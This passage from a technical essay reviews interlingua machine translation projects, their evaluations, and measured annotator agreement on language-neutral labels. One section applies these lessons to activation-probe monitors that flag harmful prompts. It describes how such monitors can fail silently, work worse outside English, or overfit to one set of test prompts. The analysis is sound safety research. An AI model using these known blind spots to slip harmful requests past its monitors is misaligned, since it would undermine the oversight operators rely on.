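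Mitamura and Nyberg's *Controlled English for Knowledge-Based MT* describes extensive restrictions on writers. The vocabulary contained 60,000 words and phrases, drawn from about 50 megabytes of existing documents. Wherever possible, each word had only one meaning for each part of speech. Writers had to use "start" instead of "turn on", and "extend the cylinders and retract the cylinders" instead of "extend and retract the cylinders". A checking program rejected any sentence it could not analyse, and the writer had to rephrase it.

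The developers had hoped to eliminate ambiguous words, but this proved impractical, so the program prompted the writer to resolve the remaining cases. For example, "Secure the gear with twelve rivets" can mean that the rivets fasten the gear, or that the gear to secure is the one with twelve rivets. In a simplified frame, the action is SECURE and its object is GEAR, while RIVET is either the instrument of SECURE or a description of GEAR. The writer chose a reading, the program stored the choice as a tag in the text, and the analyser then built one frame. Together, the restrictions and the writers' choices left nearly every sentence in the developers' tests with a single frame.

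Even when the program produced a single frame, it could be the wrong one. Mitamura and Nyberg give the example "Do not stand directly under a hoist." The controlled grammar allowed an adverb to modify only a verb, so the program attached "directly" to "stand" and not to "under". Because it found only one analysis, it accepted the sentence without asking the writer to clarify it, and the translation followed a reading the writer had not intended. Such errors were harmless only when both readings had the same translation. The developers were considering tighter semantic rules and a request for confirmation in doubtful cases, but such a request helps only if someone has already identified the doubtful sentences.

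At CETA, by contrast, the analyser returned no complete structure when it failed, so the builders could see which sentences it had missed. KANT's developers made failures rarer by narrowing the grammar, but some of the remaining failures no longer gave any visible sign.

### The cost of an ontology

An interlingua without words from a natural language needs an ontology, which somebody has to write. The best-known estimate of the work comes from Mikrokosmos, an ontology for translation at New Mexico State University. Mahesh estimates in *Developing Ontological Foundations for Interlingua*, based on the experience of building it, that about 50,000 concepts and the relations between them take 10 to 20 person-years. That is 2,500 to 5,000 concepts per person per year, or roughly 11 to 23 every working day, and nobody can keep up that pace without leaving a great deal out.

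Mahesh recommends leaving formal definitions out of the ontology, because they take too much work to write on a large scale and intuitive descriptions are enough for translation. Builders don't have to state what distinguishes every concept from similar ones. For example, they can make WALK and RUN separate concepts without explaining how walking differs from running. The ontology does need even coverage, though. If it gives a default value of some attribute for one concept, it should give one for every other concept that could have the attribute, because patchy knowledge is useless during processing, however much effort went into collecting it.

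Builders kept their interlinguas coarse because almost any meaning can be broken down further. KANT's designers called this problem a "horizon effect", in which each added detail exposes the need for more. If a frame for "tighten the bolt" records the tool, somebody will then want the tool's size, and after that the system of units. KANT's designers stopped well short of representing speaker intentions. This omission did little harm in manuals, where nearly every sentence either instructs or informs.

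People close to the field disagreed about whether an ontology was worth the expense. Mahesh maintains that one costs little more than a dictionary with good semantic information, which an interlingua system needs anyway. Boitet reports that KANT's ontology cost more than its linguistic knowledge, which in turn cost more than that of less ambitious transfer systems. Neither publishes accounts, and they are discussing different systems. Even if Mahesh is right, the ontology is a major expense, and it yields a coarse inventory of concepts.

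Mahesh is more optimistic about whether different people would come up with the same ontology. The major ontologies of the time organised their concepts in strikingly similar ways, and he thought it feasible to merge them or agree on a common one. However, two people with similar ontologies may still choose different concepts for the same word in a text.

### DLT and modified Esperanto

Distributed Language Translation (DLT), a project of the Dutch software company BSO, used Esperanto, a language constructed for international use, instead of inventing its own interlingua. Toon Witkam, who led the project, recounts its history in *History and Heritage of the DLT (Distributed Language Translation) project* (Witkam, 2006). He had the idea in his car in 1979. He did not know Esperanto at the time but had read that it was perfectly regular, and he imagined it as a standard interface between the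 languages of the European Community.

The plan was for the sender's computer to translate a text into the intermediate language, with the author's help where needed. The text would travel over a network in that form, and each recipient's computer would translate it automatically. In *Interlingual MT*, Witkam (1987) set the goal of high-quality translation without later correction for a fairly wide range of informative texts. Ambiguities therefore had to be resolved during translation.

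Witkam therefore modified Esperanto to remove its ambiguities. Pool (2007), an outsider to the project, examined how well this had worked in *Web-Scale Expressivity and Ambiguity in a Translation Interlingua*. He chose twelve ambiguous English sentences from websites about health and human rights and translated them by hand into the version of the language that the project had documented in the 1980s. The language could express every meaning he wanted. It prevented most grammatical ambiguity but not most semantic ambiguity.

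The health advice "Avoid prolonged exposure to excessive heat and humidity" illustrates the difference. Grammatically, "humidity" can go with "heat", with "excessive heat", or with either of two longer phrases. DLT's language distinguishes these four readings with word endings and small marks before the word for "and". But none of the four forms shows whether readers should avoid heat and humidity separately or only in combination. The designers left some of this ambiguity in deliberately, because they did not want to force a choice that neither the source nor the target language was likely to express.

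Alan Melby of Brigham Young University, who had worked on a similar system, warned the project about this kind of problem in 1984. He wrote that his own team had concentrated too much on grammar and had underestimated ambiguous words. He and the DLT team agreed on a blind test, which took place in January 1987. The system translated four unseen English texts, with 600 different content words, into French by way of Esperanto. The judges assessed only its word choices, comparing them with those of professional translators. Witkam reported that the system passed reasonably well.

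The team had written a large program that chose between senses of a word using taxonomies, rules of inference and probabilities. In the second half of the project, they used collections of texts with their translations instead. Victor Sadler, in charge of semantics, measured how close two nouns were in meaning by counting the grammatical contexts they shared. For example, "tea" and "coffee" would be close because both occur as the object of "drink" and "pour". This method needed no separate ontology because the knowledge of the world came from the texts.

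The change made the modifications to Esperanto largely pointless, and by the end of the pilot project the team had abandoned nearly all of them. Context resolved ambiguities better than special marks did, and with ordinary Esperanto the team could also use existing Esperanto texts. Witkam concluded that Esperanto was no longer the key issue in the technology.

BSO never turned DLT into a product. The pilot project had cost up to 6 million ECU, the European accounting unit that preceded the euro. Witkam estimated that a product would cost 18 million ECU if it handled controlled text in four languages, and more than 200 million if it handled unrestricted text in twelve. No partner was willing to invest, and the pilot ended in 1990. Boitet finds it surprising that BSO let its researchers switch to a completely different approach in 1988 instead of trying to put the existing system to use.

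Of all these projects, DLT has the most direct bearing on language models. Its team began by designing an unambiguous representation but ended up estimating a word's meaning from the words that appear around it, which is roughly how a language model learns. They switched for practical reasons, after trying the first approach for several years.

### UNL and the pull of English

The Universal Networking Language (UNL) was a project of the United Nations University in Tokyo. In its first phase, from 1997 to 1999, more than 16 partners worked on 14 languages. UNL represents a sentence as a graph whose nodes are concepts and whose links are relations such as agent and object. The name of each concept starts with an English word, because all the developers knew English, and adds restrictions to narrow the sense. For example, the bare entry "look for" covers every sense of that phrase. Adding that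 it is an action, that a human does it and that it affects a thing narrows the entry to the sense "try to find".

Sérasset and Boitet, who built the French generator, report in *On UNL as the future "html of the linguistic content"* that participants disagreed from the start about what the graphs should contain. Their example is the German sentence "Hans schwimmt sehr gern", literally "Hans swims very gladly". One proposal was to encode the deep structure of an equivalent English sentence, with LIKE as the main concept, Hans as the one who likes, and swimming as what he likes. The other was to encode the meaning directly, with SWIM as the main concept, Hans as the swimmer, and WILLINGLY as the manner.

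Sérasset and Boitet call the English-based version a linguistic pivot and describe it as "disambiguated abstract English". It gives better translations, but only a program or someone with a good command of English can produce it. They call the other version a semantic pivot. People who don't speak English can write it more easily, but it loses subtle differences in the source sentence, which lowers the quality.

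Neither version looks neutral, because the linguistic one has the structure of English and the supposedly semantic one has the structure of German. An interlingua is supposed to remove this divergence, which is the same as the one between "I like eating" and "Ich esse gern". If partners follow different conventions, a generator may receive two quite different graphs for the same meaning.

The French generator also had to do work that an interlingua was meant to make unnecessary. When a graph contained a concept missing from the French dictionary, the program substituted the nearest one and chose at random if several were equally near. Because of mismatches between languages, the graphs also lacked some details, such as a person's sex or the degree of politeness. Sérasset and Boitet thought no program could fill these in perfectly and relied on heuristics. After these repairs, their program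 applied a conventional transfer step to the graph, so the interlingua served as the source language of a transfer system.

### Abstract Wikipedia

At least one large hand-built project, the Wikimedia Foundation's Abstract Wikipedia, is still under way. Volunteers write an article's content once in a language-independent form, and functions for each language then turn it into sentences. A listing on Wikimedia Phabricator, the developers' task tracker, describes the first stage as a launch in an "initial, local-only form".

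The project grew quickly in the spring of 2026 but remained small. It reached its 500th content page on April 6 and its 1,000th on April 10 (Wikimedia, 2026). By comparison, the Kashmiri Wikipedia reached 10,000 articles that month. In May, the team was asking the Malayalam, Bengali, Dagbani, Arabic and Indonesian editions whether they were interested in trying abstract articles, according to Wikimedia's *Tech News 2026* (2026). A July newsletter, announced on Wikifunctions' project chat (2026), still covered basic matters such as syntactic tables and data types.

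Abstract Wikipedia has no analyser. People write the abstract content directly, so the step that failed at CETA does not occur. This design makes sense for an encyclopedia, but even a complete success would provide little evidence about whether a program can extract a language-neutral meaning from whatever someone types.

### Separating the interlingua from the restrictions

TITUS and KANT worked in narrow fields with controlled input and gave usable translations, whereas CETA and DLT aimed at broader material and never went into regular use. The success of TITUS and KANT may be due mostly to these restrictions rather than to the interlingua. Mitamura and colleagues write that KANT is accurate "precisely because it takes advantage of a controlled source language" and a well-defined field.

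Systems without a pure interlingua also benefited from restricted input. Boitet reports that Systran, a general commercial system, produced drafts so poor that professional translators threw them away and started again. Xerox later adapted Systran to a controlled language and used it satisfactorily to translate from English into several languages. The Canadian system TAUM-METEO translated only weather bulletins, and human editors eventually had to make fewer than five changes per hundred words. If restricting the input helps every design this much, KANT's success is weak evidence for using an interlingua.

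The failures are just as hard to interpret, because a good design could have failed for the same reasons. Boitet attributes CETA's lack of operational use mainly to institutions. French researchers at that time could hardly start a company, and the defence agency that funded them had no use for the system. DLT ended because it lacked an investor.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from Grenoble, where a group switched from pivot to transfer and tested its old and new Russian–French systems on about the same amount of text. However, Boitet's 1987 report also lists other changes, including new programming methods, a way to recover from partial failures and longer units of translation. Any improvement could have come from these.

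The reports may also be biased, because their writers had a stake in the work. Witkam was describing a project that he had started, and he ends by offering its documentation as a free blueprint. Boitet belonged to the group that replaced the pivot, so he had reason to find the replacement convincing. Their admissions therefore deserve more trust than their praise. Witkam had nothing to gain from reporting that his modifications to Esperanto were dropped, nor did Mitamura and Nyberg from publishing the hoist sentence. Mahesh's colleague Nirenburg held that an interlingua can ultimately be evaluated only through the applications that use it, which requires measurements rather than recollections.

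### Predictions for a monitor

If the builders' experience carries over to language models, a monitor should avoid the all-or-nothing problem, because the model computes activations for any text and the probe always returns a score. But this also removes a warning that CETA's builders had, since the probe gives a score even when the model has barely understood the prompt. Its errors should therefore look like ordinary results, as with the hoist sentence. Vauquois's safety net suggests sending a prompt to another check when the model handles the prompt's language badly. That requires a separate measure of how well the model has understood the prompt, because the harmfulness score does not provide one.

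Losing the surface expression should matter much less for monitoring than it did for translation, since a request for help with a poison is equally harmful in the passive and the reflexive. A more likely problem is that the activations retain too much of the surface expression and the probe relies on it. Boitet's objection would still apply to concepts that depend on wording, such as rudeness, because a representation of meaning alone might lose what the monitor was supposed to detect.

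UNL's history suggests that a shared representation will lean towards the main language used to build it. UNL's concepts had English names because English was the language its developers shared. Nobody names the concepts in a language model, but if most of its training text is in English, they could also lean towards English without anyone choosing this. A monitor would then work best in English and in languages that express information in similar ways. It could seem to work equally well across languages when tested on a few European ones, but still do badly in Telugu.

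The builders' experience is most discouraging about coverage. Mitamura and Nyberg found that controlled English works well when a central office produces the documents, trained writers use it every day, an editing program enforces the rules and the subject is narrow. None of these conditions holds for chatbot users, so good results on a tidy set of test prompts may not last. Boitet describes TAUM-Aviation, a Canadian transfer system for aircraft manuals, whose developers fitted it so closely to the landing gear's hydraulics that it was very difficult to adapt to the rest of the aircraft. A probe fitted to one collection of harmful prompts could have the same defect, and its developers would not notice until they tried it on prompts from another source.

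Most of the work of building an ontology should be unnecessary for a monitor with only two labels, but the horizon effect could return on a smaller scale. Once operators divide "harmful" into weapons, fraud and self-harm, they will find requests that fall between the categories and want more categories for them. Mahesh's advice to keep categories coarse would apply here too, at least until the operators have shown that people can agree on their existing labels.

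## Measured tests of translation through an interlingua

Outsiders rarely evaluated the output of an interlingua system on texts that its builders had not chosen. The best-documented exception is a series of evaluations by the US Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which was funding three machine translation projects in the early 1990s. One of these projects was Pangloss, for which Hovy and Nirenburg had planned a language-neutral ontology.

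### ARPA's evaluation of January 1994

White, O'Connell and O'Mara, in *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies*, describe a round in January 1994 that compared the research systems with systems already in regular use. Each system translated 20 news passages into English from French, Spanish or Japanese. Half of the passages were about company mergers and acquisitions. Thirty English speakers judged the results on three measures, none of which required them to know the source language:

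- Comprehension: the judge read the translation and answered six multiple-choice questions about it. The score is the share of correct answers.
- Fluency: the judge marked each sentence from 1 to 5 for how well it read as English, without seeing a correct translation.
- Adequacy: the judge saw an expert translation cut into fragments, usually shorter than a sentence, and marked from 1 to 5 how much of each fragment's information the machine's version contained.

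For fluency and adequacy, a mark of 1 counts as 0 and a mark of 5 counts as 1, so a sentence marked 3 contributes 0.5 to the average. A translation can be perfectly fluent but not adequate, as when a sentence meaning that a bank bought a rival is translated as "The bank sold a rival".

| System | Source language | Comprehension | Fluency | Adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPANAM | Spanish | 0.798 | 0.520 | 0.719 |
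| Pangloss | Spanish | 0.570 | 0.176 | 0.377 |
| XLT | French | 0.851 | 0.554 | 0.786 |
| Candide | French | 0.781 | 0.524 | 0.638 |
| PIVOT | Japanese | between 0.386 and 0.509 | 0.211 | 0.223 |

All these scores are for fully automatic output. Pangloss came last of the six Spanish systems on every measure, and the Pan American Health Organization's SPANAM came first. Pangloss's adequacy score corresponds to an average mark of about 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.9 for SPANAM.

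PIVOT, a commercial product of the Japanese company NEC, was also designed around an interlingua, and it did much better against its rivals. Of the three Japanese systems, it scored best for fluency, tied for best in adequacy with Systran, which had no interlingua, and came second in comprehension. An interlingua ought to help most between languages that arrange information as differently as Japanese and English do, but a ranking of three systems is weak evidence for that. The winning scores were also very low, with PIVOT's fluency score corresponding to an average mark of 1.8 out of 5.

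The judging was fairly rough. Only one person judged each translation and gave it all three scores, so a bad impression could carry over from one measure to the next. White and colleagues found that the judge, the text, the subject matter and the order of the texts all had significant effects on the scores. Even so, Pangloss trailed SPANAM by too much for the judging to explain. The gap was 0.34 in both fluency and adequacy, while the pooled standard deviation for all the results was 0.03.

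Scores from different source languages are harder to compare. In 1992, ARPA tried to make them comparable by having professionals translate English articles into each source language, then using the systems to translate them back into English. White and colleagues dropped this method because they could not tell whether a low score was due to the system or the professional translation. Similarly, when a probe is tested on translated prompts, a low score could be due to the probe or the translation.

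### Which Pangloss ARPA tested

Pangloss mostly did not translate through an interlingua, so its scores do not count heavily against interlinguas. Frederking, Nirenburg and colleagues describe three versions of the system in *Integrating Translations from Multiple Sources within the Pangloss Mark III Machine Translation*. Mark I, a pure interlingua system, did badly in ARPA's first evaluation, in the summer of 1992. The team then built Mark II as a stopgap. It was a simple transfer system that looked up words and phrases in bilingual lists, and it scored better. Mark III ran both kinds of engine alongside a third that reused pieces of existing translations.

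ARPA almost certainly tested Mark III. Frederking and colleagues date that version to January 1994 and report that the team enlarged its phrase lists from 68,000 to 174,000 entries between October and December 1993 for the January evaluation. The scores therefore reflect a mixture of translation methods, and what they imply about interlinguas depends on how much of the output came from the interlingua engine.

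Each engine translated the parts of a sentence it could handle and gave each translation a quality score. The program weighted each score by the number of words covered and chose the sequence of translations that covered the whole sentence with the highest average score per word. In *Three Heads are Better than One*, Frederking and Nirenburg give the example of a Spanish sentence about the airline VIASA, which "contaba con" (had) eight aircraft. Translating "VIASA" alone, with a score of 2, and "contaba con" as a set phrase, with a score of 10 per word, gives the three words an average of (1 × 2 + 2 × 10) / 3 = 7.33. Splitting the phrase after "contaba" gives an average of 3.0, so the program keeps the phrase together.

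In the full sentence, VIASA had eight aircraft with an average of 13 years' flying when it was sold to Iberia. The program built its translation from 19 pieces, none of them from the interlingua engine. Nine came from the phrase lists, seven from a dictionary, two from a vocabulary written for the interlingua engine but used here for plain lookup, and one from the store of existing translations. Most pieces gave a human editor several options. Taking the first option each time gives "In a minute of his inn to Iberia, VIASA was rely on eight airplane, who were have in average 13 years of experience with space flight." If Pangloss produced its January test output this way, its fluency score of 0.176 is not surprising.

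The interlingua engine's output was worse. *Toward Multi-Engine Machine Translation* (Nirenburg and Frederking, 1994) lists the engine's seven proposals for the sentence, which include "eight airplane" and "do". For the six Spanish words meaning "on average 13 years of flight", the engine produced "thirteen in".

### How much the interlingua engine contributed

The Pangloss papers give worked examples but do not report the interlingua engine's overall share of the output. A second example, from the version that ARPA tested in September 1994, is a little more favourable to the engine. *Applying Statistical English Language Modeling to Symbolic Machine Translation* (Brown and Frederking, 1995) gives the system's translation of a Spanish sentence that says a court will examine an appeal on Wednesday but will not rule on the case until next August. The interlingua engine contributed to three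 pieces of the translation. Two of them, "the court" and "the case", could also be assembled from the other engines' words. Only the interlingua engine produced the third, which wrongly translated "next August" as just "august". The program chose this piece largely because it gave a bonus to proposals that covered more words.

In the same example, the program passed over a better translation from the interlingua engine. The engine had proposed "will study that remedy" for the court's examination of the appeal, which is awkward but close. The program instead used the dictionary's words and produced "inquire into that borrowed capital". Brown and Frederking had given the interlingua engine a low weight because it generally performed poorly, often leaving words untranslated or dropping modifiers. Its small share of the output therefore reflects both the quality of its translations and the low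 weight they gave it.

The one direct comparison between the engines comes from Nirenburg and Frederking, who counted the keystrokes an editor would need to turn each engine's version of a 2,060-character passage into a reference translation. The version from the interlingua engine, which analysed meaning, needed 1,883 keystrokes, slightly more than the 1,829 for word-for-word dictionary lookup. The combined system's version needed 1,716. But a human translator's version still needed 1,542, because there are many correct ways to translate a passage and the reference was only one of them. Since a competent human scored almost as badly as a dictionary, the measure cannot support fine distinctions, and Nirenburg and Frederking were not satisfied with it either.

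The engine contributed little, although Nirenburg (1994), in *Pangloss*, writes that the knowledge-based work took most of the project's resources. In a later test without this engine, the engine that reused existing translations supplied about 52% of the words in the output (Brown 1996, *Example-Based Machine Translation in the Pangloss System*). It looked for stretches of the input in 726,406 pairs of Spanish and English sentences and needed almost no knowledge of either language. The project's successor, Pangloss-Lite, had no interlingua engine. *The Pangloss-Lite Machine Translation System* (Frederking and Brown 1996) mentions only a slot where somebody could add one.

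The ARPA evaluations were not a fair test of the interlingua engine. ARPA set their timing and frequency after the project had started, and Frederking and colleagues point out that a knowledge-based system takes longer to mature than other kinds. SPANAM, by contrast, had been in regular use and had recently received significant improvements. The results suggest that an unfinished interlingua was of little use for translating news. Pangloss never produced a finished one, so the results do not show how well it would have done.

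A Japanese branch of the project had a similar problem. *Filling Knowledge Gaps in a Broad-Coverage Machine Translation System*, by Knight, Chander and colleagues, describes a system with an ontology of about 70,000 concepts. Tens of thousands of common Japanese words were not yet linked to it, so many sentences produced no interlingua. The team built a second path that went straight from the grammatical analysis to lists of possible English words, and a statistical model of English then picked the most likely sequence. Even when the system produced an interlingua, it sometimes stayed close to the languages being translated. For example, the representation of a plan to found a company still contained a grammatical relation for the adjective "new", because a true semantic relation was too hard to compute.

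Knight and colleagues also made their system less prone to the all-or-nothing failure that had troubled CETA. Older systems rejected any interpretation that broke a rule of the ontology, such as the rule that only people can say things. Theirs gave each relation in an interpretation a score between 0.01 and 1 and multiplied the scores, so an odd interpretation ranked low but could still be used if nothing better was available. Japanese has no articles, so the interlingua often lacked the information needed to choose between "a" and "the". A separate statistical program inserted articles into the finished English text and was right 81% of the time, compared with 96% for human editors.

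### KANT's ambiguity test

*Coping With Ambiguity in a Large-Scale Machine Translation System*, by Baker, Franz and colleagues, reports a test of how far KANT's restrictions on vocabulary and grammar reduced ambiguity. KANT's developers ran 891 sentences through six versions of the analyser and counted the parses, or possible analyses, for each sentence.

| Vocabulary | Grammar | Unlisted noun compounds | Domain model | Average parses per sentence |
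|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | General | Allowed | Off | 27.0 |
| General | General | Barred | Off | 10.2 |
| General | Controlled | Allowed | Off | 8.4 |
| Controlled | General | Allowed | Off | 1.7 |
| Controlled | General | Barred | Off | 1.6 |
| Controlled | Controlled | Barred | On | 1.5 |

The domain model was KANT's ontology for heavy machinery. In "Measure the voltage with the voltmeter", "with the voltmeter" can grammatically describe either the measuring or the voltage. The analyser looks up VOLTMETER, finds that it is a kind of measuring device, and checks which attachments the model permits. A measuring device can be the instrument of MEASURE, so the analyser can accept the first reading and reject the second.

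The rows combine restrictions, so they do not isolate the effect of every restriction. But the first and fourth rows differ only in vocabulary, and restricting it cut the average number of parses from 27.0 to 1.7. The general vocabulary added 117,000 entries from a Webster's dictionary, with a separate entry for each sense of a word. If two words in a sentence have three senses each, there are nine combinations of senses before grammar adds any more.

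After the vocabulary was controlled, all the other changes together lowered the average by only 0.2. The domain model was switched on only in the last row, where the grammar also changed, and the two together lowered the average by 0.1. Baker and colleagues expected a more complete model to do better, but in this test the ontology contributed very little. Most of the gain came from controlling the vocabulary, which a monitor's operator cannot do.

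The average number of analyses per sentence fell further when writers also chose between the remaining readings. In *Controlled Language for Multilingual Machine Translation*, Mitamura (1999) reports an average of 1.04 on a test of about 750 sentences, 95.6% of which received a single meaning representation. By then, KANT was in production use for French and Spanish.

These figures measure ambiguity, not translation accuracy. A sentence with a single wrong analysis, like the one about the hoist, counts as a success. The 891 sentences also came from a collection the developers used to check the system while building it, so the results are probably better than they would be on new manuals.

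### Interlinguas learned by translation networks

Neural translation revived the interlingua as a representation that networks learn instead of one that people write. An encoder network turns the source text into activations, and a decoder network generates the target text from them. In November 2016, Google researchers described a single encoder and decoder shared by several languages. Only a marker at the start of the input specified the target language.

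In *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, Johnson, Schuster and colleagues showed that a network could translate between languages for which it had seen no paired examples, which researchers call zero-shot translation. They trained one network on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish, then had it translate Portuguese into Spanish. It scored 21.6 on BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. A network trained on both directions of each pair scored 24.8. Translating in two steps, from Portuguese into English and then into Spanish, scored 30.9. For Spanish to Japanese, the zero-shot score was 9.1, against 18.0 in two steps.

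So the network had learned something that carried over between languages, but English was still a better interlingua than its activations. The gap was wider for the pair of languages that differed more. A small amount of direct training on Portuguese and Spanish closed the gap for those two languages, with a score of 31.8.

Johnson and colleagues looked for the interlingua directly by plotting the activations for 74 sentences in English, Japanese and Korean. Sentences with the same meaning grouped together across languages. In another of their networks, however, the activations for some zero-shot translations from Portuguese formed a separate region. Translation quality tended to fall as a sentence's activations got further from those of its other translations.

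In *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale*, Kudugunta and colleagues (2019) studied a later and much larger Google network. They compared its activations for 103 languages and found that they clustered by language family, and partly by script. The encoder's activations for a source sentence also depended on the target language, unlike a true interlingua text, which would be the same for every target language.

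These differences matter less for a translation system than they would for a monitor, because a decoder trained on many languages can learn where each one's activations lie and adjust for it, while a probe fitted only to English prompts has not learned to do this. Training can reduce the differences, at least on a small scale. In *The Missing Ingredient in Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation*, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2019) penalised an encoder for representing a sentence and its translation differently. Zero-shot translation between French and German then matched translation through English in quality.

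### SONAR and the Large Concept Model

Meta's SONAR is the closest modern equivalent to an explicit interlingua. Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot (2023) trained its encoder to turn a sentence in any of 200 languages into a single list of 1,024 numbers, and its decoder to write a sentence in any of those languages from that list alone. They also trained speech encoders to produce the same list for a spoken sentence as for its written form. SONAR's translations were competitive with those of a similar-sized translation network that was not limited to a single list, and far better than those any hand-built interlingua produced on unrestricted text.

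In December 2024, Meta introduced the Large Concept Model, which predicts the next sentence of a text as a SONAR list instead of predicting the next token. Meta trained the model on English only, yet it could summarise texts in other languages because SONAR's encoder and decoder handled everything specific to a language. The REFLEX programme had also aimed for this transfer between languages, and concept monitors depend on it. However, Meta's team found that a small change to the numbers in a SONAR list could greatly change the decoded sentence, especially if the sentence contained links or unusual numbers.

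Dragunov and colleagues (2025) changed the training method in *SONAR-LLM*. Their model still predicts a SONAR list for each sentence, but in training they scored that list by the words the decoder produces from it instead of by its distance from the correct list. Two lists can be close together and decode to different sentences, so distance turned out to be a poor guide to meaning even in a space designed for distance to reflect meaning.

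The best translation systems today are mostly large language models and do not use an explicit interlingua. General models compete with those built for translation. In the 2024 shared task of the Conference on Machine Translation, for example, human judges put the general model Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the top group for most language pairs. A large language model can use the activations for every token of the source text as it writes each word of the translation. It can therefore draw on a shared meaning where that helps and still follow the original's use of the passive or choice of words, information that Vauquois found his pivot did not preserve.

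## How far people agree on language-neutral labels

Disagreement over how to apply a set of labels matters as much for detectors as for translation, because developers train and test detectors on examples that people have labelled. If a detector's output matches one competent person's label but not another's, nobody can tell whether the output is a mistake. Several projects have measured how often people agree on labels meant to suit any language.

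### Concepts and roles in translated news

The Interlingual Annotation of Multilingual Text Corpora project (IAMTC) brought together six American research sites in the early 2000s. Dorr, Passonneau and colleagues (2010), in *Interlingual annotation of parallel text corpora*, call it the first effort to annotate several translations of the same texts with interlingual content. Helmreich, Farwell and colleagues, in *Interlingual Annotation of Multilingual Text Corpora*, describe the sites' plan to collect 125 news articles in each of six languages (Arabic, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Spanish), along with three independent English translations of each article, about a million words in total.

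Comparing three translations of the same text can reveal differences in interpretation that a single translation would hide. One Spanish article criticised a policy for its "sesgo concentrador", which the three translators rendered as "concentrated bias", "bias toward concentration" and "centrist slant". An interlingua should give all three the same representation if the translators only chose different words, but different representations if they understood the phrase differently. Helmreich and colleagues leaned towards different representations for this phrase.

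The project planned three levels of representation. The first was a grammatical tree without function words such as "the". The second replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with concepts, and grammatical relations such as subject with semantic roles such as agent. The third, the only one meant to be an interlingua, would represent "X bought a book from Y" and "Y sold a book to X" identically. The agreement figures come from the second level, which Helmreich and colleagues say is not an interlingua.

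The concepts came from Omega, an ontology of 110,000 concepts that combined several older resources. Annotators had to label each word twice, once from the part of Omega derived from WordNet and once from the part derived from Mikrokosmos. WordNet is a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, and Mikrokosmos is the hand-written ontology for translation. Annotators could choose more than one concept if several seemed to fit. They held weekly discussions while learning the task, but the project allowed no discussion during the test.

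### Measuring agreement between sets

Passonneau, Habash and Rambow (2006), in *Inter-annotator Agreement on a Multilingual Semantic Annotation Task*, analysed the results for texts with up to ten annotators each. Because annotators could choose several concepts, Passonneau and colleagues needed a measure that gave credit for partial agreement. They used a distance called MASI, which compares two sets of labels *A* and *B*:

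distance = 1 − *J* × *M*

*J* is the number of labels the sets share divided by the number of distinct labels in the two sets combined. *M* is 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but each has a label the other lacks, and 0 if they share nothing.

Suppose one annotator labels a word {COST} and another labels it {COST, MONETARY_VALUE}. They share one label out of two, so *J* is 1/2, and the second set contains the first, so *M* is 2/3. The product is 1/3, so the distance is 2/3, which is high for two people who probably understood the sentence in the same way. If the first annotator had chosen {COST, EXPENSE} instead, *J* and *M* would both be 1/3 and the distance would rise to 8/9.

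Krippendorff's alpha then corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the average distance between annotators who labelled the same word, and *D*ₑ is the average distance between labels drawn at random from the whole collection. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If *D*ₒ were 0.40 and *D*ₑ were 0.95, alpha would be 1 − 0.40/0.95, or about 0.58.

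The correction matters most when one label is far more common than the others, as "harmless" is for a monitor. If two people each mark a random 5% of prompts as harmful, they will agree on 90.5% of prompts because both will usually choose "harmless", but their alpha will be about 0.

In the IAMTC test, alpha averaged 0.58 for WordNet concepts, 0.36 for Mikrokosmos concepts and 0.31 for semantic roles. Annotators agreed more on nouns (0.60) than on verbs (0.46). Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.67 and 0.80. All the averages are below 0.67, partly because MASI is severe.

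Annotators agreed much less when they used Mikrokosmos than when they used WordNet, which is also a little discouraging for anyone who wants neutral labels. Mikrokosmos's builders had tried to describe the world rather than the vocabulary of one language. WordNet's concepts are sets of English synonyms, and the annotators were reading English, so WordNet's concepts for an English word were likely to fit the text fairly well. This explanation is only a guess, because the two resources also differ in other ways, including how finely they divide meanings.

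Passonneau and colleagues found that agreement improved strongly with practice early in the project. It also rose when they left out the weakest annotators. Training is a real remedy, but removing people who disagree with the rest raises agreement whether or not they were wrong.

IAMTC did not test whether its labels were language-neutral, since everyone in the test annotated English. PanLex, a project that collects dictionaries, notes that IAMTC did not evaluate the interlingua's independence of language. If some annotators had worked from the Hindi originals and others from the English translations, any differences between the languages would have added to the disagreements among readers of English.

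### Labels for what a speaker wants

The closest older case to labelling intent is the Interchange Format, an interlingua for spoken conversations between travellers and travel agents. C-STAR, an international research group, used it in five countries for six languages. Its labels mostly recorded what a speaker was trying to get done, not the literal meaning of the words. This suited travel conversations, which are full of set phrases. For instance, "would you mind" signals a polite request in English, and a translator into another language doesn't need to convey the idea of minding.

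*Evaluation of a Practical Interlingua for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Levin, Gates and colleagues, 2000) describes how the labels fit together. Each label begins with one of 45 speech acts, such as giving information or accepting an offer. The annotator then adds concepts from a list of about 96, such as price and room. The speech act and concepts together form a domain action. "A double room costs 150 dollars a night" gets the domain action give-information+price+room, followed by details of the room type and the amount. "The price of a double room is 150 dollars a night" gets the same representation.

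To measure consistency, specialists at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and at IRST, a research institute in Trento, labelled the same 84 units of dialogue. They chose the same speech act for 69 units, or 82%, but the same complete domain action for only 55, or 65%. They agreed on 88% of the concepts and 86% of the details.

These percentages are not corrected for chance, but the correction would be small because there were so many labels. If two people labelled at random, using each label as often as it occurred in the full test data, they would agree on about 12% of speech acts and 3% of domain actions. The corrected figures would then be roughly 0.80 and 0.64. These are better than IAMTC's results, as one would expect from specialists labelling conversations on a single subject, but they are imprecise because they are based on only 84 units.

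One of the disagreements was over the sentence "I'd like a twin room, please", which a traveller said after hearing which rooms were available. The specialist in Pittsburgh labelled it as accepting a twin room, and the one in Trento labelled it as expressing a preference for one. Both understood the words, but they disagreed about whether the traveller was making a booking or still discussing it, and the sentence could be read either way.

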